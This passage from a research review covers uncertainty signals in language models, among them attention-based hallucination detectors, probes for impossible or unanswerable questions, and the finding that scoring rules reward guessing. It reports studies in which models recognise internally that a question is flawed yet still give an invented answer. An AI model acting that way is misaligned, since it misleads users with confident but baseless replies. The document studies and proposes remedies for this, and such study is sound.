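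This is only indirect evidence about self-attention similarity, because the comparison used the heads' outputs rather than their attention weights. It also used averages, which could hide differences between individual statements. When GPT-2 was wrong, it often predicted a common word such as "the", so these errors may not have been failures to recall a fact. Every statement had a correct completion, so the experiment did not test unanswerable questions.

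The experiment did find a difference in the hidden states that the comparison of heads missed. When GPT-2 completed a statement correctly, its hidden states began to give the final prediction a high probability around the middle layers, whereas when it was wrong, they gave the prediction a moderate probability from earlier layers onward. The similar attention fits the finding by Cheang and colleagues that correct answers and errors based on associations share much of the flow of information from a person's name.

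### Questions that match the passage

Unanswerable questions in reading tests are often about the same things the passage discusses. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) explains that the workers who wrote them for SQuAD 2.0 had to stay on the paragraph's topic and mention something in it. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that some earlier datasets used automatically generated unanswerable questions that were easy to spot.

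Chen, Hua and Xiao scored each question by the share of its words that also appear in the passage. The answerable question scored higher in 99.3% of pairs when the unanswerable one had nothing to do with the passage, but in only 57.3% when the unanswerable one was about the passage. Guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly.

Attention can match words by meaning as well as spelling, but even an unanswerable question has many words it can match if the question is on the passage's topic. For the earlier question about the whaling treaty's name, a careful reader would look at the sentence about the treaty whether or not it gave the name, and would have to read it to find out that the name was missing. It would therefore be appropriate for a model's attention to be similar in the two cases, and any difference would have to show up in what the model did with the information.

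Success on an easier dataset can be misleading for the same reason. Chen, Hua and Xiao took questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several passages, and replaced a needed passage with a distractor. A score that measured only how well each passage covered the question's important words ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly. An attention measure could also do well on such pairs by detecting an off-topic passage rather than a missing answer.

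### Can a model attend to a gap?

Missing text leaves no token to attend to. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AbsenceBench* that this makes omissions hard for language models to notice. They gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and sets of changes to computer code. A short program could solve every task by comparing the two versions line by line.

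Fu and colleagues scored the lists of missing lines by F1. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6%. GPT-4o scored 42.0% and Mixtral 8x7B 14.7%. Code was the hardest, with a top score of 40.0%. The models were much better at finding added text. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of removing any, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Models newer than these, which all date from 2025 or earlier, may do better.

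To test their explanation, the researchers replaced each removed line with a marker, either the phrase "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores. The table shows average F1 scores in percent.

| Model | No marker | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

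The phrase raised scores by 16 to 22 percentage points. The average improvement of 41.9% that Fu and colleagues report is relative to the original scores. One would expect this increase if the models had needed something to attend to, but a marker also makes the task easier by showing where to look, so the model only has to find the same place in the original and copy the next line. The phrase also worked better than the underscores, although both gave attention a target, so the meaning of the marker mattered too.

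Fu and colleagues call their account an initial hypothesis. They did not measure attention weights, and other explanations are possible. In *Attention Overflow*, Sileo asked models to suggest items missing from a list. With about 100 items, leading models from mid-2024 began to suggest items that were already on it. Sileo attributes this to the need to attend to every item at once to avoid repetition. On this account, models struggle to keep track of too much text that is present, rather than to attend to text that is absent.

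In a more realistic test, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*) had language models check medical notes against transcripts of consultations. They paired each accurate note with a copy containing one error, and tried eight ways of setting up the check. The models gave the flawed copy a lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

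Checks improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of accurate ones. This supports the idea that models find a gap more easily when they have specific facts to look for. But even this method missed most omissions, and Fox and colleagues also measured only the models' judgements, not their attention.

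Neither study tests the usual kind of unanswerable question, which specifies the missing information. When a question asks for a treaty's name, the model only has to detect that the passage doesn't give one, without first having to work out that a name might have been left out.

### When the sink responds

The sink may itself reveal that nothing in a passage matches. In the softmax example, the scores (2, 1, 1, 1) and (−3, −4, −4, −4) produced the same weights because every score fell by the same amount. Suppose there is also a sink whose score stays at 3. Its weight is

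$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^2 + 3e} \approx 0.56$$

with the higher passage scores, and more than 0.99 with the lower ones. The overall level of the passage scores is no longer lost, because the sink provides a fixed point for comparison.

Luo and colleagues observed that attention to the first token rose as the documents given to a model became less relevant. They gave models questions from HotpotQA and PopQA along with 20 documents, which were either the best search results, results ranked 41 to 60 or 81 to 100, or documents chosen at random.

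The effect wasn't strong enough to use directly for filtering documents. Even when all the documents were irrelevant, some still received a lot of attention, so the researchers trained the attention heads to attend to an instruction at the start of the prompt instead. Other measures of attention can also reveal uncertainty, but they are generally based on particular heads or tokens rather than the similarity of whole attention maps.

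The sink's weight can also change for other reasons. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that sinks tend to be weaker in longer texts, so a difference in length could be mistaken for a difference in relevance. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that the sink also carries information about the whole input and influences the output, so it may do more than absorb unused attention.

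The documents in Luo and colleagues' experiment also differed in topic, which makes the change easier to detect than a missing fact in a relevant passage. An unanswerable question from SQuAD 2.0 may match its passage as well as an answerable one does, and we would then not expect the passage scores to fall relative to the sink's. Testing this would require passages of equal length and unanswerable questions on the same topic as their passages.

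## Which measurements of attention do reveal uncertainty?

Attention weights can help predict wrong answers when researchers measure particular heads at particular tokens instead of comparing whole attention maps. Sometimes only a few heads are useful. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) gave 20 documents, one of them relevant, to Llama 3.2 3B. Only 2 of the model's 672 heads scored above 0.2 for attention to the relevant document. The highest-scoring heads attended to it more when the answer was correct. Almost all the evidence on such measurements concerns wrong answers to answerable questions.

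### Attention to the passage or to the reply

While a model writes, each head divides its attention between the text it was given and the reply so far. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tested whether this division changes when a reply departs from its source. For each head, they averaged the attention weights on the supplied tokens, averaged those on the newly written tokens, and calculated

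$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}.$$

Suppose 100 supplied tokens share 0.8 of a head's attention and 10 new tokens share 0.2. The averages per token are 0.008 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.02), or about 0.29. Averaging keeps a long passage from getting a high ratio just because of its length.

Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so each token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of the reply and trained a logistic regression on these averages to predict whether the source supported that stretch. For labels, they had GPT-4o mark unsupported statements in news summaries and answers to Natural Questions.

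The attention classifier did about as well as a probe on hidden states. When trained on answers, it had an AUROC of 0.912 on other answers and 0.853 on summaries, compared with 0.914 and 0.836 for the probe. When both were trained on summaries and tested on answers, the probe did slightly better, at 0.847 against 0.820. When the text was split into eight-token chunks instead of pre-marked stretches, the attention classifier transferred better than the probe in both directions, but its AUROC was only about 0.66.

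A classifier of this kind depends on what each head does in a particular model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of heads in the same positions in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For an unsupported token, the two models' ratios were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. The paper's detector ignores the order of heads within a layer. When trained on labeled replies from some models and tested on others, it beat the best alternative by up to 14 AUROC points. It also uses token probabilities, so attention does not account for all of its performance.

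### Distance from uniform attention

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how far each head's attention is from an even spread. For attention weights $a_1, \dots, a_T$ on $T$ tokens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform attention is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{T} a_i \log \frac{a_i}{1/T} = \log T - H(a),$$

where $H(a)$ is the entropy of the weights. With four tokens, equal weights of 0.25 give a divergence of 0. Weights of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have an entropy of 0.94 nats, so the divergence is ln 4 − 0.94 ≈ 0.45. If one token gets all the attention, the divergence reaches its maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39.

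A head can have a high divergence without having found anything relevant. A head that gives 0.97 of its attention to an attention sink and 0.01 to each of three other tokens has a divergence of 1.22, much higher than that of a head that gives 0.7 to the right word. Van Dijk therefore averaged each head's divergence over the answer tokens and trained a logistic regression on labeled answers to determine how much each head matters and in which direction.

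In three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones was 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, van Dijk also checked answer length, prompt length and the number of digits in the answer, which did little better than guessing.

On HotpotQA with Mistral 7B, the method scored 0.78, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.55 for perplexity. (Perplexity is the inverse of the average token probability, where the average is the nth root described earlier.) The method has an advantage over these two baselines because it is trained on labeled answers and they are not. It scored slightly below a trained probe on hidden states on TriviaQA (0.835 against 0.850) and above it on TruthfulQA (0.906 against 0.823), though the TruthfulQA result rests on only 216 samples. Van Dijk took all of the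 baseline scores from other papers.

Very high divergences were more common in wrong answers, although one might expect an unsure model to spread its attention widely. Van Dijk suggests that the heads may concentrate on misleading tokens, but attention on a sink could produce the same pattern. The probe also reached 0.77 using only the prompt's tokens, so part of what it detects may be the difficulty or familiarity of the question.

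The evidence that the signal is strongest on names is weak. Named entities made up 73% of the words with the top 1% of divergences, but they also made up 67% of all 1,445 words in that analysis. The top 1% was only about 15 words.

### A drop in attention to the preceding token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) found a signal that doesn't require labeled answers in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII. The correct answer was gloves and a dagger, but the model's reply included a falcon. One head in layer 29 gave the preceding token a fairly large share of its attention throughout the reply, except at "falcon", where the share dropped sharply. Most heads gave the preceding token little attention at any point, and averaging over all heads largely hid the difference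 between correct and wrong answers.

Their method, RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification), picks the head in each layer that attends most to the preceding token, on average over the reply. It then calculates a confidence $c_i$ for each token from the token's probability $p_i$, the head's attention weight on the preceding token $a_{i,i-1}$, and the confidence of that preceding token:

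$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_i = \alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)\,a_{i,i-1}\,c_{i-1}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ was 0.2 for models without instruction tuning. Suppose the preceding token has a confidence of 0.9 and the new token a probability of 0.6. If the attention weight is 0.8, the new confidence is 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.70. If the weight falls to 0.2, it is only 0.26. The uncertainty of a reply with $N$ tokens is

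$$u = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln c_i,$$

and RAUQ uses the highest value from the middle third of the layers.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on 12 sets of questions, summaries and translations. Its average AUROC across four models was 0.716, only slightly higher than perplexity's 0.710, while semantic entropy averaged 0.640. RAUQ adds less than 1% to the time it takes to generate a reply, whereas semantic entropy added about 450%. Many of the wrong answers that RAUQ rated as certain were common misconceptions, which semantic entropy also tends to miss.

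Attention looks more important in a test that removes the attention weight from the formula. In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the prediction rejection ratio from 0.413 to 0.330. The ratio measures how much the remaining answers improve as the most uncertain ones are discarded, and is 0 for random discarding and 1 for the best possible order. However, the formula without attention is a weak baseline, because it gives 80% of the weight to the preceding token's confidence and only 20% to the current token.

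### How fragile is the answer?

Instead of just reading attention weights, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, disturbed the heads to see whether the prediction held. They took the model's answer and recalculated its token probabilities 40 times, each time switching off a random 15% or so of the heads in one layer. The attention weights in that layer stayed the same, but the disabled heads contributed nothing. For each answer token, the disagreement among the $S$ resulting distributions is

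$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p^{(s)}),$$

where $\bar p$ is their average. This quantity, called mutual information, differs from ordinary entropy. If every disturbed version gives "garden" and "bedroom" 50% each, the average distribution has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each version, and the difference is 0. If half the versions are certain of "garden" and half of "bedroom", the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version has 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The main version of the method reduces the score when the competing tokens have similar meanings, then averages it over the answer. It needs no labels.

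The table shows prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3 4B. The first three datasets supply a passage, and BabiQA consists of short artificial stories. TriviaQA was used without passages, so the model had to answer from memory.

| Measure | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
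| RAUQ | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| RAUQ with entropy in place of probability | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Fragility | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Fragility worked best on two of the three datasets with passages and worst on TriviaQA. Kim and colleagues had predicted this contrast because attention heads carry information from a passage to the answer, while feed-forward layers store much of a model's factual memory. When they removed the passages from SQuAD, fragility became significantly worse than the answer's probability. Replacing probability with entropy improved RAUQ's results on CoQA in all four models, which suggests much of its performance comes from the output distribution rather than from attention.

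Fragility was most useful for answers that looked certain. Among BabiQA answers with above-median confidence, 31% of the fragile ones were wrong, compared with 10% of the robust ones. Discarding the more fragile half of these confident answers reduced their error rate from 16.0% to 5.6%, while discarding the same number by entropy reduced it to 9.2%. But when the task covered all answers, adding fragility to a classifier that used confidence and entropy did not improve it overall.

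### Attention that leads to the wrong reply

Attention to a particular phrase can predict an error even when averaged over all heads. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten models a user's statement of belief and asked whether the user held that belief. The correct answer was always yes, even if the belief was false. For false claims, they measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the claim. The average share was higher before wrong answers than before correct ones in all ten models, and significantly so in nine. In the largest Qwen model, it was 7.1% before wrong answers and 3.8% before correct ones. Differences in claim length did not explain the result.

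The models often went wrong by checking whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. Telling them not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for expressions such as "I believe" and "I think". The extra attention may therefore reflect which question a model is answering rather than how unsure it is. Nguyen and Salim also reduced attention to the claim while the models wrote their answers. This raised accuracy on the belief questions from 73.9% to 82.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, but made little difference in eight of the other models and lowered accuracy in one.

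Some attention heads seem to make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025) hid a fact in a long text, had Llama 3.1 8B find it, and then asked whether the model was sure. The model kept its correct answer only 67.5% of the time. They looked for heads that attended strongly to the word "yes" or "no" when the model wrongly changed its answer. Switching off the top five raised the rate to 82.5%, but switching off 20 lowered it to 54.0%.

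On other question sets, switching off these heads also made the model stand by wrong answers more often, and on MathQA, the hardest set, it made the model less likely to stand by correct ones. The heads therefore affect how readily the model says "yes" when challenged, but they don't reliably distinguish justified doubt from unjustified doubt.

### What happens with unanswerable questions?

None of these experiments tested whether the measure separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Chuang and colleagues studied only passages that contained the correct facts. Van Dijk, Vazhentsev and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues measured the quality of replies to ordinary tasks. The fragility experiment used the original SQuAD, which lacks the unanswerable questions added in SQuAD 2.0. The belief questions and the hidden facts also had correct answers.

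In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) applied RAUQ to unanswerable questions. One test used passages that contradict themselves. Every question in it was unanswerable, so AUROC measured how well each method separated acceptable replies from unacceptable ones, not unanswerable questions from answerable ones. In Qwen 2.5 7B, RAUQ scored 0.709, and a version that replaces attention to the preceding token with average attention to the input tokens scored 0.722. Perplexity scored 0.504 and semantic entropy 0.469.

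Attention may not even explain the improvement. A head's weights add up to 1, so its average weight on 300 input tokens can't exceed 1/300. With a weight that small, the attention term almost disappears from RAUQ's formula, and $c_i$ is roughly $\alpha p_i$ for every token after the first. If the calculation starts as in the original method, the uncertainty becomes

$$u \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i + \frac{N-1}{N}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

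The first term ranks replies exactly as perplexity does, and the second depends only on their length. When $\alpha$ is 0.2, the second term is 0 for a one-token reply and 1.45 for a ten-token reply. The version that averages over the input may therefore beat perplexity mainly because its score also depends on reply length. The original RAUQ uses larger attention weights, so attention could still contribute to its score. Hajji and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ to maximize AUROC on the same benchmarks, an advantage perplexity did not have.

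For Mistral 7B, a version of RAUQ that averages over heads gave low scores to answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, high scores to questions about invented things, and scores in between to unanswerable SQuAD questions. The two SQuAD groups provide the fairest comparison because their passages and questions are alike, but their scores were hard to tell apart. The questions about invented things came from a different benchmark, so their higher scores could partly reflect the format of the questions or the length of the replies.

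## Why do models answer questions that they internally mark as unanswerable?

A probe can often detect from a model's hidden states that a question is unanswerable, yet the model may answer it anyway. The signal may not reach whatever part of the network produces abstentions. Training may have made the model more likely to answer than to admit ignorance, or a familiar name in the question may suppress a default tendency to decline. The signal may also be weakest on the questions that models wrongly answer, which would make the mismatch between the signal and the model's behavior smaller than it appears.

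### Impossible problems in mathematics and code

Du and Hu studied problems that formal rules make impossible, using a language model to generate 800 matched pairs in mathematics and 800 in Python code. Both problems in a pair use the same kind of operation, but only one has a result. The impossible ones include 84 divided by 0, the square root of −9 in the real numbers, and a Python command to convert the letters "abc" to a whole number. Prompt length predicted which problems were impossible no better than chance (AUROC 0.498).

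They tested 11 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they removed from all the hidden states the 100 directions along which those of answerable prompts varied most, which left hidden states that depend less on topic and wording. They then computed a difference-of-means direction from answerable to impossible prompts and scored each new prompt by its cosine with that direction. The AUROC averaged 0.939 over the models and the two subjects, and was never below 0.841. Without the removal step, it averaged 0.907. The direction reached only 0.61 at telling hard solvable problems from easy ones, so it doesn't just measure difficulty.

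Scores vary widely around the average, depending on the type of problem. In a breakdown for eight models, most of them from an earlier round of the study, division by zero and square roots of negative numbers, which can be recognized from a single symbol, scored 0.97 to 1.00. Matrices that have no inverse, which take a calculation to spot, scored 0.55 to 0.96, and trigonometric functions at undefined points scored 0.67 to 0.87. The paper's opening example, the cotangent of −540°, is in this last group. Its Python example, which calls a text function on a number, is in the code category with the lowest score in six of the eight models. Models may therefore answer some impossible questions because they barely detect the problem, rather than because they detect it and answer anyway.

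### Is there a separate mechanism for refusing?

Post-training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research traced this behaviour to a single direction in the hidden states. Du and Hu computed that direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. If models handled impossible questions through the same mechanism, the refusal direction and the impossibility direction should point the same way. Their mean cosine was 0.087, an angle of about 85°. Du and Hu conclude that the models have a routing failure, in which the hidden states represent that a question is impossible but the trained refusal mechanism doesn't respond to that information.

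The cosine is low partly because of the removal step. The mean cosine was 0.240 in the full hidden states, and it was 0.781 for Gemma 3 4B on code. Du and Hu attribute about four-fifths of this overlap to topic, format and other features that answerable prompts share. But later layers receive the full hidden state, so the lower cosine alone can't show that the refusal mechanism doesn't respond to impossible questions.

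Harmful and impossible prompts also look very different, and that alone could make the directions computed from them differ. Du and Hu therefore compared only impossible prompts. They computed the direction between those where the model pointed out the problem, for example by calling the result undefined, and those where it answered anyway. This behaviour direction had a mean cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and only 0.08 with the refusal direction. The figures come from six combinations of model and subject, with about 50 prompts each. In two of the six, the 95% interval for the cosine with the impossibility direction included zero.

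A positive cosine here means that the prompts a model objected to scored higher for impossibility, on average, than the prompts it answered. Recognition and behaviour are therefore somewhat connected, and weak recognition probably explains some of the failures.

The refusal mechanism may also be the wrong one to examine. Across eight combinations of model and subject, the models objected to between 31% and 58% of the impossible prompts, but never with a plain refusal such as "I cannot answer". Instead, they correctly said that the result was undefined or that the code would raise an error. There is no obvious reason for this to share a mechanism with declining to help someone build a weapon. The low cosine rules out one route from recognition to abstention but does not identify the one models use, and Du and Hu acknowledge that they did not measure every candidate.

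They also looked for signs of conflict inside the network, because one component might detect the problem while another continued answering. They tried 12 measures, several of them based on attention, and found none usable. One measure of the mismatch between the spread of attention and the position of the hidden state had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.59 on the mathematics pairs.

### Steering, and models before instruction tuning

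Du and Hu steered four models to test whether the impossibility direction affects their replies. They added the direction on answerable prompts to make the models object, and subtracted it on impossible prompts to make them answer. They measured how often the reply changed as expected, minus how often it did so with a random direction of the same size. In Mistral 7B, the difference was 33 to 44 percentage points on both code and mathematics, whether they added or subtracted the direction. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 14B, it was 35 to 52 points on code, but results on mathematics were less reliable because strong steering often turned the replies into gibberish.

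Steering worked less well on questions from SQuAD 2.0, where adding the direction increased objections to answerable questions by only 4 to 24 points. The reverse test was impossible to interpret because the models had abstained on at most four of the unanswerable questions before steering. The causal evidence therefore mainly concerns formally impossible questions, and there is little for questions with missing context.

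The separation between recognition and refusal seems to exist before instruction tuning, and tuning did not remove it. Du and Hu compared six instruction-tuned models with base models. In the base models, the impossibility direction already detected impossible mathematics with a mean AUROC of 0.977, and its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was low. That similarity was only 0.037 higher on average in the tuned models. It hardly changed between the base and tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but that base model rarely refuses harmful requests, so its refusal direction is only a stand-in.

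The steering results depend on labels that language models helped assign. The first author reviewed uncertain cases but not every reply. A second check, also model-assisted, rejected 10 of 37 apparent changes in Mistral's replies about code. An earlier version of the analysis detected objections by keyword, and counted normal answers followed by an irrelevant warning as objections. Under stricter rules, 17 of the 24 steering effects became smaller. The 0.40 cosine also depends on this kind of label, but the AUROC of 0.939 depends only on which prompts are impossible.

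### Reasoning models that notice the problem and continue

Reasoning models write out their working, so researchers can check whether the models notice a flaw in a problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 flawed mathematics problems. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or had no solution. Abstention rates ranged from 17.9% for a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek R1 to 52.5% for Qwen3 14B.

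On 31% to 54% of the problems, the models were still reasoning when they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. They invented an answer less often, on 17% to 29%. One problem was to evaluate an expression containing the undefined symbol ⊗. In one attempt, the model kept returning to the missing definition, considered that the problem might lack information, and then went back to guessing what the symbol meant.

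The researchers interrupted the failed attempts at many points and asked for a final answer. The models said "I don't know" at least once in 19% to 47% of the attempts that ended in an invented answer, and in 53% to 85% of those that never finished. Because a single abstention was enough for an attempt to count, these figures overstate how consistently the models recognized that the question was unanswerable. On average, they abstained at only 6% to 37% of the interruptions in attempts that ended in an invented answer and 10% to 28% in unfinished attempts, compared with 70% to 87% in attempts where they eventually abstained. In most failed attempts the models could also explain what was wrong, but the researchers told them that the question was unanswerable when asking for the explanation.

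Probes on the models' internal activations classified problems as answerable or unanswerable more accurately as the reasoning went on, and their accuracy passed 80% by the end in most models. By then, the model may have written that something is missing, so a probe could be detecting that text. The accuracy also covers all the problems, including those where the model correctly abstained, so it doesn't show how well the probes did on the problems where the model failed to abstain.

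*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* also proposes a remedy. A probe checks the model's reasoning after each segment. If the probe classifies the problem as unanswerable, the software inserts an instruction not to guess and to say "I don't know" if anything is missing. It also prompts the model to finish early. The researchers tested this on 284 unanswerable and 284 solvable problems.

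| Model | Abstention, original | Abstention, with remedy | Accuracy on solvable problems, original | Accuracy, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (R1-trained) | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 7B (R1-trained) | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen 14B (R1-trained) | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

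Abstention rose by 24 to 53 percentage points with little loss of accuracy. The inserted instruction was essential. When the researchers stopped the reasoning early without it, all five models invented more answers than they had originally. The probe helped but was not essential. Without the probe, inserting the instruction whenever an interrupted model said "I don't know" still produced abstention rates of 42% to 74%. A well-timed reminder evidently makes models act on information they already have. It is less clear how much the timing matters, and inserting the same instruction at random points for comparison would help settle this.

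### Judging a question and answering it

The gap is also visible without access to hidden states. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected more than 15,000 flawed science questions from students. One question asks for the F1 of a classifier with 95% accuracy, 90% precision and 85% recall on data with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. These numbers contradict each other, because that precision and recall would make the accuracy about 88%. GPT-4 calculated F1 when it was simply given the question, but pointed out the contradiction when asked whether the question had a problem.

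The researchers gave 1,000 flawed questions to four models with three different prompts. The table shows how often each model identified a problem.

| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint about possible issues | Asked whether the question has an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
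| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The last column probably overstates how well the models can recognize flawed questions. Every question in the test was flawed, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. In Wagner's experiment on false premises, telling Llama to look for them made it challenge 57% of the sound questions too. Without a matching set of sound questions, we can't tell how much of the difference between the columns comes from recognizing flaws and how much from a greater readiness to object.

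Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of replies in which GPT-4 identified a question's flaw when asked about it but not when asked to answer the question. In about 35%, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In one question, a player took 561 club cards from a collection of 543 and returned 111, and GPT-4 calculated that 93 were left. In about 25%, it answered the part of the question that made sense. For example, a question about enthalpy in metalworking began with the false statement that quenching is the same as tempering, and GPT-4 explained enthalpy without mentioning the mistake. Such a reply leaves an error uncorrected but may still give the user most of what they wanted, so it is a milder failure than an invented number.

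The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B on its own replies to the answering and judging prompts. Each training reply began with a special token that marked it as an answer or a diagnosis, so that the model would learn to choose between the two before writing the reply. With the ordinary prompt, the fine-tuned model identified 67.8% of the flaws, up from 10.8%, while its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, stayed at about 34%. Since none of the training replies came from a stronger model, the improvement supports the idea that Qwen already had much of the necessary knowledge.

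It is less clear that the model learned when to object. All the training questions came from the flawed collection, so fine-tuning may have taught it to object more often in general. In a version trained on replies from a GPT model, the opening token did not match the rest of the reply on 27.5% of the flawed questions. That version also chose the diagnosis token for about 20% of the GPQA questions, but then answered every one of those questions.

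### Do tests reward guessing?

Training could make models prefer answering even when they have reason not to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers optimize models for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, so it beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, scores about 1/365 on average. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

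OpenAI's summary of this research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Accuracy alone favours o4-mini, but if each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

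Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ in the prompt and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the probability $p$ of being correct is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, for example, a wrong answer loses 9 points. This rule is equivalent to the penalties that Wang and colleagues used, except that the prompt also states the threshold. Stating it may matter, since the models Wang and colleagues tested hardly reacted to penalties alone.

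The argument applies less directly to unanswerable questions. If a question has no correct answer, a guess can't be right, so it scores no better than abstaining. Models would have to carry over a habit of guessing from the answerable questions that make up most tests. Some evidence suggests they do, since the reasoning models in AbstentionBench abstained less than the ordinary models they were built from.

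Incentives can't be the whole explanation, though, because base models also rarely abstain, and they haven't yet been trained to do well on tests. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the chat version of Llama 2 7B refused unanswerable questions more often than the base version did, so post-training can increase abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue separately that base models make errors on facts with no pattern behind them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That explains mistakes about real people's birthdays, but not why a model gives a value for an undefined expression.

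Their argument rests on mathematics and a survey of benchmarks, not on an experiment that changes the scoring. Measuring the effect would require training copies of the same model with and without penalties for wrong answers, then testing them on unanswerable questions.

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influence each other as it prepares a reply. They found that features associated with being unable to answer were active by default when a user asked a question, and that features for familiar names suppressed them. The model correctly said that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognize. When the researchers activated the features for a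 known answer, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

This mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default refusal. Cheang and colleagues found this kind of error hard to detect with probes.

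*Do I Know This Entity?* supports this account with the steering experiments described earlier. It also found that features identified in a base model controlled refusals in the chat version. Instruction tuning seems to have attached refusal to a familiarity signal that the base model already had. The base models that Du and Hu tested also had a signal for impossibility, but tuning did not connect it to refusal in the same way, possibly because developers explicitly train models to admit when they don't recognize a person but seldom train them to object when asked for an undefined cotangent.

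Familiarity doesn't fully explain these answers, even for questions about names and concepts. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones, and cites earlier findings that models invent more about a concept the rarer it is in their training data. If the default refusal were reliable, models would abstain most often on the least familiar concepts. Perhaps an invented medical term made of ordinary medical words is familiar enough to suppress the refusal.

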